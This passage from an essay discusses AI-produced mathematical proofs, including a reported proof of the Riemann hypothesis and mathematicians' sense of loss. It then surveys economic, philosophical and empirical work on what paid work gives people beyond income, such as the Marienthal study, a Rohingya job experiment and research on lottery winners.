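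Then on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kai Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. They also confirmed that its theorem matches the library's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so there is little doubt that the computer checked the right statement.

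No journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof by early December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, the result was verified but not understood. The Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

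Human effort still made a difference to this proof. Alpöge worked on it for about six weeks and steered Claude towards a promising approach before Claude, in his word, "outpaced" him. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". But few mathematicians had access to the model Alpöge used, which was an internal version of Claude. For everyone else who had hoped to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, premise 2 was already close to true, at least when it came to finding the first proof.

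### What mathematicians felt they had lost

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, collects short reactions gathered in the days after 6 October. The hosts wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". The contributors chose to write, so they may be more upset or more impressed than most of the community. The reactions, together with the essays and interviews, still show that mathematicians were mourning several different things.

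Some mathematicians lost the chance to be first. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, woke on the last day of a holiday in China to find messages about a list of solved problems. It contained almost all the major open problems in his field, including one he had tried many times with ChatGPT. Buckmaster said the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent months circulating a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some 900 pages long and written without AI, but Alpöge announced his own proof before the draft was finished. By Masullo's own account the draft still has a number of problems, so he may not have been close to a proof. Mathematicians have always risked being beaten to a result, but in Wu's account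 a single competitor beat nearly everyone in his field on the same day.

Others missed the slow progress that used to come before an answer. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in November that old questions were now getting "straight-up answered, rather than slowly illuminated" by a series of clues. His post, which Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes, also mentions a recent proof by Yupan Liu, who had used AI. As recently as 2025, Aaronson would have ranked it among the year's top results in complexity theory, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened. So even people who still prove important theorems may get little notice. Alpöge also wrote of loss in the note announcing his proof, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He called it natural to see the result as an end, "in my case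 a loss of a principal guiding light", though he believed it was the dawn of something greater.

Open problems also belong to the mathematical community. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, described them as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or even centuries, and that gave them structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. They are also a kind of currency, because mathematicians earn recognition by solving them. Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, accused OpenAI of grabbing as many of these problems as it could. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

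A human mathematician, Thurston, once had a similar effect. He proved so many results about foliations, his first subject, that within a couple of years his colleagues were advising one another to stay out of it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, though he believed that plenty remained to be discovered. Collas, who retells the story, concludes that results can arrive fast enough to destroy the conditions that make people want to keep thinking about a subject. The example supports the medallists' fear, but it also shows that people can leave a field while it still has open questions. After the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians began asking what it implied about the original statement, which is how new problems usually arise.

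Several people worried most about the young. Supervisors often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills, and the medallists count students among their profession's most precious resources. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years on the effort mathematics demands. Collas is more hopeful. With AI, he writes, a doctoral student can test in an afternoon an intuition that used to take months, and can learn with almost no effort that she was asking the wrong question. But he worries that universities will push students into checking and labelling machine output, because that work is easy to fund and measure, even though it doesn't train judgment. Both outcomes are forecasts, and doctoral admissions and hiring over the next few years will be much better evidence than anything people wrote in the autumn of 2026.

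Complaints about credit were more specific. Wilton objected that OpenAI's papers named no authors, and that its models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge. Some researchers now fear that they handed their ideas to the companies by using AI tools, and they may talk less openly about unfinished work. But not everyone whose work the models used was resentful. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two nearly unrelated problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

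Hampshire wrote that universities employ mathematicians to teach and review but also expect theorems from them, and he doubted that anyone would pay beginners to appreciate what machines had proved. He might have to do mathematics in the evenings. In the world that the numbered argument assumes, where everybody has enough, he could do it all day, but the other losses would remain.

### Theorems as residue

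One view is that machines have not touched what matters most, the understanding that Thurston thought people had wanted from the four-colour proof. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, developed this idea in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, using his own work as an example. He says his second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove and straightforward to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The theory those definitions belonged to later took up much of a 700-page book by other mathematicians. But his standing rose permanently because he solved a famous conjecture with the help of one of the definitions. Bessis complains that in his profession definitions earn no credit and explaining things to others counts against you.

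Collas calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its "product". Anyone can count the residue, and any trained mathematician could in principle have produced it, but each person has to develop understanding anew. Both are part of a loop in which mathematicians use their understanding to decide where to look and gain more understanding by looking. AI is now strong at the part of this loop that yields theorems. Collas argues that the damage comes when universities mistake that part for the whole loop and stop funding the rest.

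Bessis is nonetheless "puzzled, worried, and sad", because a public that believes mathematics is about theorems may see no further need for mathematicians. The Fields medallists also call problem-solving a mere "tool and proxy" for understanding, which is why they are alarmed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the goal but predicts that their objections "will not age well". He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and it may likewise take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces. So the disagreement is about whether people will keep seeking understanding once they no longer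 need it to get results.

Reactions to the Riemann proof support Thurston's claim that mathematicians want more than theorems. They had wanted this one for 167 years, and many were dissatisfied when they got it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. People still have work to do in finding the proof's ideas and explaining them.

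It is less clear how long humans will keep doing this work. Collas wrote in August that no AI system yet chose which definitions were worth making. Two months later, some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model was inventing its own problems, and Alpöge reported that Claude had made technical advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. Collas accepts that machines may come to choose the definitions too, but replies that somebody would still have to recognise a good choice. That is true, but recognising a good definition is a much smaller role than inventing one, and Hampshire refuses to accept that role as a consolation.

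### Hampshire's reply and the Library of Babel

Hampshire concedes to the optimists that if AI finds beautiful proofs and explains them clearly, mathematicians could still study, judge, present and enjoy them, and could even write their own for fun. He finds this answer evasive because it leaves out discovery, which for him is one of the ways people have encountered the divine. He thinks that even learning old mathematics depends on discovery. A student who works through a theorem is retracing another person's path, and the chain of teachers and books leads back to somebody who saw it for the first time, whereas a machine's proof has no such person at its origin.

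Hampshire's main example comes from Jorge Luis Borges, who imagined a Library of Babel that contains every possible book. Hampshire asks whether authors would go on writing if the library were under construction in front of them and some mechanism picked out the masterpieces. In a harsher version, a demonic librarian reads an author's mind the moment he begins a story, completes it in a million ways and publishes the best. Hampshire believes the author would still write, but asks why anyone would force him to endure this. In a second example, the author may interpret other people's books and share his taste, but may never write again.

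The second example is unfair to the optimists, because people are still free to prove theorems themselves. The first is closer to the mathematicians' situation, though it may understate their loss. A novel can express its author even if a better one exists, but a theorem is the same whoever proves it, so a mathematician who finds that hers is already known has less left that is her own.

Collas answers Hampshire by dividing discovery into two parts. One is priority, or being first in the public record, which machines will make scarcer. The other is coming to understand something that was confusing, which a person can do even if someone else has done it before. He says researchers already assume that another trained mathematician could have found any of their results, so in a sense they have always lived in the library. He adds that later machine proofs can't take away what people have already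 discovered and taught one another.

This is a good defence of learning, and of the mathematics that people did before 2026. It is less convincing about research. A result that somebody else could find is very different from one already in a repository. A doctoral student may struggle with a problem for three years because nobody knows the answer. If she could have the answer in an afternoon, she might still want to work it out herself, but she would need another reason to start. Collas also makes an argument that helps Hampshire. He says mathematicians keep their sense of where to look only by practising research, so people who only judged machine output would gradually lose the ability to judge it. If so, appreciation cannot replace discovery for long, even for someone who would be happy with appreciation alone.

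Age also affects how mathematicians respond. A reader of Hampshire's essay, who describes himself as a senior researcher, replied that machines had not killed chess (a later section discusses this comparison) and that mathematicians were entering a fascinating new era. He also admitted that older researchers' seats are "much more comfortable" than those of the young. Bessis has already proved a famous conjecture, which makes it easier for him to call theorems residue. Hampshire is afraid that he will never have the chance to prove theorems of his own.

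### Anger and grief

Much of what mathematicians wrote in the autumn was about OpenAI's conduct. Wilton wanted named authors, submission to journals, and information about how the company chose its problems and how often it failed. OpenAI could meet all of these demands by changing how it behaves. An independent group of mathematicians that advises on AI had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and according to Woit, OpenAI ignored the group's recommendations. Truthout's article argues that the whole dispute is about companies' decisions, and that blaming the power of the technology lets them escape responsibility.

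The Navier–Stokes dispute cannot fully explain the grief, which began before it. Hampshire had published his essay weeks earlier, and he told his readers to "forget about accuracy or even attribution". OpenAI's August release was also comparatively careful. People helped to prepare the manuscripts, every argument had a Lean certificate, and the company claimed no human authorship. The Riemann proof, from a rival company, at least had a human author whom others could consult, as Tao noted, but it also caused anger. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Maynard, however, was mildly dissatisfied because he would have preferred a person to find the proof, not because of how it was released.

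The enthusiasts' reactions call for as much caution as the mourners'. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which floated on the stock market in the week of his announcement, and Nguyen works for Google DeepMind. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called 6 October the start of "a new era" before anyone had had time to digest the work. Sauer's reaction is more persuasive because he described in detail what had impressed him. He concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what a mathematician does rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human, which would leave them a shrinking role. He wrote this within days of the release and did not say what the expanded role would be.

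Nicholas Williams, in the same collection, expected mathematicians to keep thinking about their subject and working out which conjectures are good. But he saw the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart, and he called this sad "for those of us who like to solve problems". He would have had reason to be sad even if OpenAI had done everything that Wilton asked.

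## What work gives people besides income

Mathematicians were losing work that most of them loved. Many people would happily give up their work, so it is less clear that they would miss anything except the wage. That depends partly on economics, because a fully automated economy might still have jobs for people, and partly on what a job gives someone who doesn't need the money.

### An economy that can spare its workers

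In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use computers to do every kind of useful work. In the model, computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Either people or computers can do any task, and the economy divides tasks between them to maximize output.

Restrepo calls some work "bottleneck" work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of this work grows too, or its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, advancing science, delivering goods and keeping order. He calls the rest "supplementary" because growth can continue without more of it. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges may fall into this group, and he suspects academic economics does too.

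In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Suppose AI did all the farming and people did all the deliveries. Computing power would keep growing and food would pile up, but the number of drivers would stay the same, so growth would stall until computers made deliveries too. In trade, each country gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well, but that principle doesn't reserve deliveries for people here, because computing power grows without limit and computers end up doing some of every essential job.

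Workers in Restrepo's model still earn a wage. A worker who does something a computer could do saves the computing power it would have taken, and no employer will pay her more than that computing power is worth. Restrepo writes the wage as A × CEU, where CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work she can do, and A is the output of one unit of computing power. People in supplementary jobs that computers don't do earn less than this limit, because if they earned more, it would be cheaper to automate their jobs.

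An example with invented round numbers shows how labour's share of income could shrink as computing power grows. Suppose there are 4 billion workers, that reproducing each one's work takes 10^18 calculations a second, the top of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain, and that this much computing power yields $50,000 of output a year. Then no worker can earn more than $50,000, and together they earn at most $200 trillion. If machines supply as much computing power as the workforce, total output is $400 trillion and workers get half of it. If machines supply 99 times as much as the workforce, output is $20,000 trillion and workers still earn $200 trillion, which is now 1 percent. If half of them then stopped working, output would fall by half a percent, and with computing power growing by 10 percent a year, growth would make up the loss in under three weeks.

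That economy may be far away. Restrepo uses an estimate that all the world's computers together can do about 10^21 calculations a second, enough to replace only a thousand of the workers in this example. But many tasks may need much less computing power than a brain has.

Restrepo concludes that people would lose the sense that others would miss their work. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Few individuals are indispensable even now, but refuse collectors as a group are, as people notice within days of a strike. In Restrepo's economy, workers would be dispensable even as a group. Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that human effort makes no difference to the results, is strictly false in that economy because each worker still saves some computing power, but it is close enough to true to support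 the worry.

Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo himself claims only that much of today's work *may* never be automated. He thinks hospitality, live performance and entertainment could go on providing "familiar and meaningful work". Growth doesn't depend on these jobs, but few people care about growth for its own sake, and an innkeeper whose guests come back every summer matters to them whatever she adds to national output.

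*Discussion*, a published reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), questions whether computers could replace all work even in principle. Sports fans want to watch human beings struggle, so no amount of computing power would make up for the absence of athletes. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a superhuman medical system because it lacked one. Both examples are convincing because they involve different kinds of work. Parents go to a doctor to get their child well, but the athlete is part of what the fans are paying for. Work like the athlete's is much safer from AI, though it employs far fewer people today.

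Thompson and colleagues also point out that people who have met their basic needs may want their wealth to provide fulfilling work, among other things. Restrepo's model measures what work produces and does not account for this desire. Full automation could therefore make people worse off by their own standards even as output rose sharply, unless AI could offer them something equally fulfilling.

### From Aristotle to Arendt

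Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. The remark is part of a defence of slavery, but it fits his view that work is valuable only for what it brings about. He thought that people are busy in order to have leisure, and that the activities worth doing for their own sake, above all contemplation, belong to leisure. He also thought that leisure takes training, and he blamed Sparta's decline on laws that had trained its citizens for war and never for peace.

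On this view, automation takes away nothing essential from people who know how to use their time. It might not even spoil intellectual life, if Aristotle was right in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that those who know pass their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. Hampshire, who mourned the loss of discovery in mathematics, would strongly disagree. The view's weak point is its assumption that useful activity is only a means. A nurse would want her patient to recover just as much if someone else were in charge, but she can also value being the one who helps.

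Karl Marx thought that work could be fulfilling, but also that freedom lies beyond necessary work. In his manuscripts of 1844 he argued that wage labour alienates workers from what they make, because it belongs to somebody else, and from the activity itself, because they do it under compulsion. It also alienates them from their distinctively human powers and from one another. This criticism assumes that work could be better, and in notes on the economist James Mill from the same year he described work in which a producer would express herself in making a thing and know that it had met another person's need. Yet in the third volume of *Capital* he wrote that the realm of freedom begins only where labour dictated by necessity ends, and that a shorter working day is its basic condition.

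If freedom starts where necessity ends, then AI that did all the necessary work would be very good news, as long as a few owners didn't keep the benefits. Common ownership of the machines would solve the problem of alienated labour, but if part of the good of work is meeting someone's need, people would still lose that part because nobody would need their work.

Keynes expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030 than in 1930. Humanity would then face what he called its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic cares to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He thought this would be hard because evolution and upbringing had fitted people for the struggle to survive, and they would have to discard the habits of countless generations within a few decades. He saw an early warning in the wives of well-off men, who had lost their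 traditional tasks because of their wealth and could find nothing to replace them. He suggested three-hour shifts and a fifteen-hour week to spread the remaining work around. Incomes have risen roughly as he predicted, but full-time workers still work far more than fifteen hours a week.

Keynes's argument is more hopeful than it sounds because it is about adjustment. People who grew up never expecting to be useful might not suffer at all. But if usefulness really is valuable, a generation that no longer wanted it would have lost something without noticing.

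Hannah Arendt gives a different reason for worry in *The Human Condition* (1958). She distinguishes labour, which supplies what the body uses up and so never ends, from work, which makes lasting things such as tables, buildings and books. Both differ from action, in which people speak and take initiative among equals and can start something nobody foresaw. Arendt thought automation would probably empty the factories within decades, and that this would come at a bad time because people in modern societies had come to treat almost every activity as a way of making a living and had forgotten the higher activities that would make freedom from labour worth having. The result would be a society of labourers without labour, and she wrote that "surely, nothing could be worse."

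So Arendt's remedy would be for people to recover the other activities, especially political action, rather than to save their jobs. That remedy is less secure than it was in 1958, because AI may come to govern better than people do, and citizens with free time can't take much part in politics if machines settle public questions.

Catholic teaching bases the value of work on the person who does it. In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguishes work in the objective sense, which is what people make and the tools they use, from work in the subjective sense, which is the person working. He argues that human beings are made in God's image, can plan and decide for themselves, and become more fully human by working. Work, he writes, is "for man" and not man "for work". On this view, the dignity of a job doesn't depend on how much it produces, so a machine that produces more does not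 take that dignity away.

The encyclical also connects work to supporting a family and adding to the common good, both of which become harder when machines supply everything. Work that nobody needs might therefore give people only some of the benefits the encyclical describes. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI, repeated Pope Francis's warning that replacing more and more human work with technology would harm humanity. Leo XIV has since devoted a chapter of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to truth, work and freedom. A Catholic Stand commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, welcomes much of what the pope writes about AI but complains that the chapter falls back on the familiar language of the encyclicals of 1891 and 1981. If that is right, the omission is serious, because the older encyclicals told employers how to treat workers they depended on and offer much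 less guidance for a world in which employers don't depend on workers at all.

### Four goods and whether they need a job

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four goods that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They chose goods that many people want, that nobody can buy, and that most people have little time to find outside their jobs. They also describe cases in which a person has one of the goods without the others, and these cases show which goods could survive automation.

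Excellence means becoming good at something and doing it well. Gheaus and Herzog give the example of the young Marx, who struggled with difficult ideas while lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he would ever be of use to society. So excellence requires neither a job nor a useful result. Jobs are the main route to it now because mastering anything takes thousands of hours, and an automated economy would give people those hours. But some kinds of excellence depend on being of use. A surgeon could practise on models for the rest of her life, but if no patient ever needed her, she would not be the surgeon she had hoped to become. A later section covers whether people can still claim results as their own when AI did much of the work.

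Community, in this sense, is the experience of doing something together with people who are more or less one's equals. Workers making cheap decorations can have it even though the product is trivial, and so can an unpaid choir. But jobs bring together people who would never have chosen each other's company, and the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, whom Gheaus and Herzog quote, considers the workplace the most important place outside the family where adult citizens cooperate. Someone who dislikes a fellow singer's politics can find another choir, but colleagues who need their wages usually have to get along. A society of volunteers might have plenty of community but less of it between people who disagree.

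Social recognition depends on what other people happen to admire. Gheaus and Herzog imagine a comedian who wins applause with sexist jokes he doesn't find very funny, and insurance brokers who get no credit for designing an honest and valuable product because their industry has a bad name. Aristocrats once earned admiration for hunting, so recognition doesn't require a job. But people also want recognition for having contributed, which the philosopher Michael Sandel calls "contributive justice". In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he attributes much of the anger behind populism to the belief that money and prestige go to financiers rather than to people who produce valuable goods. This kind of recognition requires a real contribution, or at least one that everyone believes is real.

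Social contribution is the only one of the four goods that always requires the activity to be useful. It doesn't require a job, since parents and volunteers also contribute. A lonely gravedigger can contribute while having none of the other goods. Some people who worked in finance before the 2008 crash may have had the other three without contributing to society.

Gheaus and Herzog note that a basic income would make it less important for jobs to provide these goods, because people could afford to look for them elsewhere. This is convincing for excellence, community and most kinds of recognition, which people now lack mainly because they lack time. It is much less convincing for contribution in an automated economy. If machines dig the graves, a basic income gives a gravedigger free time but doesn't replace the contribution he made by digging them.

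*Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving contribution too little weight, and argues that work becomes a genuine good in life when people care about doing something for others. It claims that most people want to develop their talents *at work* only if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good. If so, losing usefulness would also damage some of the other goods. An engineer might take little pride in a perfectly built bridge that nobody will cross. The claim doesn't cover every skill, though, since a rock climber can take great pride in reaching a summit that has a road up the other side.

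### The case against work

The philosopher John Danaher thinks this account is too favourable to work. He defines work as activity that people do for pay or in the hope of it, so he isn't objecting to effort or usefulness. *The Case Against Work*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that work is *structurally* bad, meaning that the labour market has settled into a pattern that is bad for most workers most of the time, and that no individual can change by finding a nicer job. This claim falls between two others that he considers. The weaker one is that only particular jobs or practices are bad, in which case reformers could fix them. The stronger one is that work is bad by nature and no possible economy could make it good, which seems too strong. Danaher argues that even people who enjoy their jobs should object to the current system, because they should care about everyone else and because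 they may be the next to suffer.

His first reason is that employers dominate workers. Someone who needs her wage has to put up with decisions she has no say in, and liberal societies would not tolerate this from a government. In his book *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher adds that employment has become more precarious, distributes rewards unfairly, takes over people's time even at home, and leaves many of them dissatisfied. He has also gone through Gheaus and Herzog's goods one by one, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and he agrees that people can get them outside paid work. If he is right, and people can't escape the harms as long as they need jobs, then losing their jobs to machines could be an improvement.

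Other "post-work" writers emphasise how work affects people's sense of themselves. According to The New Rambler's *The Shame of Work*, David Frayne argues that work is bad, that it takes over people's lives, and that society shames them into thinking it valuable. He draws on Studs Terkel's interviews with American workers, including a steelworker named Steve Dubi who said that many people at the mill knew him only by his badge number. Gheaus and Herzog use the same interviews to show that people look to work for "daily meaning as well as daily bread". The two readings are compatible, because Dubi would hardly have been angry that his job denied him recognition if he hadn't expected work to provide it.

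Post-work writers still want people to be active. A critic of the work ethic, interviewed in The Irish Times' *Idlers of the world unite*, wants a society in which people "remain connected, active, and valued" even when the economy doesn't need their labour. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026) argues that automation is compatible with the good life if governments and worker-owned firms direct it to public ends. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, would rather use technology to make work lighter and better.

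Danaher makes a strong case against preserving jobs as they are. But much of the harm he describes comes from needing a wage and having little power, and a basic income would relieve a good part of it while people went on doing useful things. He would reply that the structure of work is very hard to reform. That is a reason to welcome the end of paid work, but it doesn't show that people would lose nothing if they also stopped doing useful things.

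Automation may also take satisfying, meaningful jobs along with the drudgery. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared how satisfying and meaningful workers found 417 occupations with each occupation's exposure to automation. In exposure estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying. In estimates from 2023, which account for language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposure means only that software might do some of an occupation's tasks, so these estimates don't predict who will lose a job.

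### Being needed

Contribution is harder to replace than the other goods because a person can contribute only if someone else lacks something she can provide. The post-work side's most serious reply is that nobody should want other people to stay in need. A firefighter shouldn't hope for fires, and a doctor should prefer a cure to a lifetime of grateful patients.

That is true, but the doctor may still lose something. People can be glad that a need is gone and also sorry that they no longer help meet it. Parents, for example, spend twenty years trying to raise children who can manage without them, and many still feel bereft when they succeed.

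The *feeling* of being needed would be easier to preserve. A government could pay people to do work that machines would do better, and give them colleagues, a routine and public thanks. O'Neill and colleagues fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", and propose instead to guarantee people jobs in areas such as education and mental health support. If people do these jobs better than machines, or if patients and pupils prefer people, the workers make a real contribution. If not, they are useful only because the government has chosen not to use a better machine. A teacher who found that out would still have her skill, her colleagues and perhaps her reputation, but she would have reason to doubt whether she was helping her pupils.

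Some needs are for a particular person. A man at his father's funeral may want his sister beside him, and a machine that comforted people better would not replace her. AI can't meet needs like this, however capable it becomes. But most people can be important in this way to only a few others, and some have no one. A bus driver with no family or close friends now has several hundred strangers relying on him every morning.

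## What happened to people who stopped working

No society has been rich enough to do without its people's work, so nobody knows from experience what life in such a society would be like. The nearest evidence comes from people who stopped working, or could have stopped, while others kept working. Some did badly and others did well, and the reasons they differed matter a great deal for the argument about AI.

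### The unemployed

The best-known study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. The factory closed in 1929 and 1930, and about three-quarters of the village's 478 families came to live on unemployment relief. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes the village in the winter of 1931–32. The villagers did less with their free time even though they had more of it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men who filled in time sheets could hardly say how they had spent the morning. Researchers who watched the main street from a window saw that men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women, who still had households to run.

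It is hard to tell how much of this came from losing work and how much from losing money. The team sorted families by attitude, from "unbroken" to apathetic. The unbroken families had 34 schillings a month for each adult, and the apathetic ones had 19. Villagers could also lose their relief for doing even casual work, which discouraged them from making themselves useful.

Later research confirms that unemployment is bad for people's mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled hundreds of studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of employed people. Part of the gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow the same people over time show that losing a job also worsens their mental health.

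In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda later proposed a theory to explain this. People take jobs for the wage, but a job also has hidden, or "latent", functions. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, gives them a share in a collective purpose, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them active. She accepted that people could find each of these elsewhere, but thought no other institution combined them all with such a strong reason to turn up. Her list overlaps with Gheaus and Herzog's four goods of work, except for the structure and the enforced activity, which few people would think to ask for.

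According to *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, the psychologist David Fryer replied that losing these benefits doesn't fully explain the damage, because unemployed people also lose control over their lives. Fryer called this a loss of agency, although it is closer to a loss of autonomy.

Jahoda's theory predicts that people in a rich automated society with plenty of money and no jobs would still suffer unless something else gave them what employment had given. Fryer's predicts that they could do well as long as they had the means and the freedom to plan their lives.

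### Work compared with money

One woman in Marienthal said the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and added, "It's not only for the money." *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her and tests her claim in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the 149 camp blocks where participants lived to three groups. In 83 blocks, participants received a part-time job for eight weeks. In 33, they received the same pay, 450 taka (about $5.30) a week, for answering a short weekly survey. In the other 33, they received only 50 taka for the survey. The larger sum was probably enough to at least double what a refugee could consume each week.

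The workers walked around the block four times a day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Hussam and colleagues told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to provide better services.

People with the job improved by 0.21 points on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. People who received only the money improved by 0.06, which could easily be chance. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 59th. That is nearly as large as the difference in depression between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. When the eight weeks were over, about 70 percent of the workers were willing to do another week for nothing.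 More than half preferred this even to an easy survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had saved. (The working paper's text puts this group at 55 percent and its abstract at 66 percent.)

This is strong evidence that work can be good for people apart from the income. Hussam and colleagues also looked for the reason, and their results fit only part of Jahoda's theory. They gave randomly chosen workers a calendar of their working days so that they could plan around them, but this did not affect well-being. People who had been most idle before the experiment gained no more than others. Workers had slightly more conversations, but the extra ones took place on their days off. People's sense of how valuable they were to their families clearly changed. Men ranked themselves higher in the family than before if they had the job, and lower if they received only money. Women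 gained from both the job and the money. The researchers warn that they did not vary most of these features experimentally, so this explanation is less certain than the main result.

The participants were also in an unusual situation. They had fled mass killings and had almost no other work available, and about 78 percent showed signs of depression at the start. The experiment therefore shows what a small job did for people with very little else. It also lasted only two months.

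Kamerāde and colleagues found that working one to eight hours a week gave unemployed people most of the mental health benefit of working full time. They used a British survey of 84,993 people of working age, most of whom were questioned more than once between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health in periods with and without a job. Unemployed men who started working one to eight hours a week gained 1.11 points on a 36-point scale, and those who started working 36 to 40 hours gained 1.78. For women, the gains were 0.93 and 1.16.

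But men who had been outside the labour force, for example because of illness, showed no reliable gain until they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction hardly changed however many hours they worked. The estimates for very short hours are imprecise, and the true gain for unemployed men could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 points. Comparing the same people over time removes lasting differences in personality, but it can't rule out that someone found a job because her life was already improving. Choice may also matter. In a related working paper, *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health*, people who worked short hours often said they did so because they wanted more freedom and autonomy.

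If the result is roughly right, it suggests that people benefit from having a job at all rather than from having their time filled, because eight hours of work leaves most of the week empty. But employers thought all of these jobs were worth paying for, so the study cannot show whether a token job would work equally well.

### People who could afford to stop

Unlike the Marienthal villagers, lottery winners gain money and can keep their jobs. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Within groups of similar players, chance alone determined how much each person won, so any difference in average well-being between larger and smaller winners is very likely an effect of the money.

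An extra $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd. The effect did not appear to fade, and people's satisfaction with their finances explained most of it. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Most of these lottery winners kept working, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that nobody needs to work to be content. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners cut their work only modestly. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, whereas the players had been earning about $35,000. Replacing those earnings would take a prize of nearly $600,000, and only 95 prizes were larger than that. The study therefore shows that more money does people a little lasting good while most of them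 keep their jobs, but it provides almost no evidence about those who quit.

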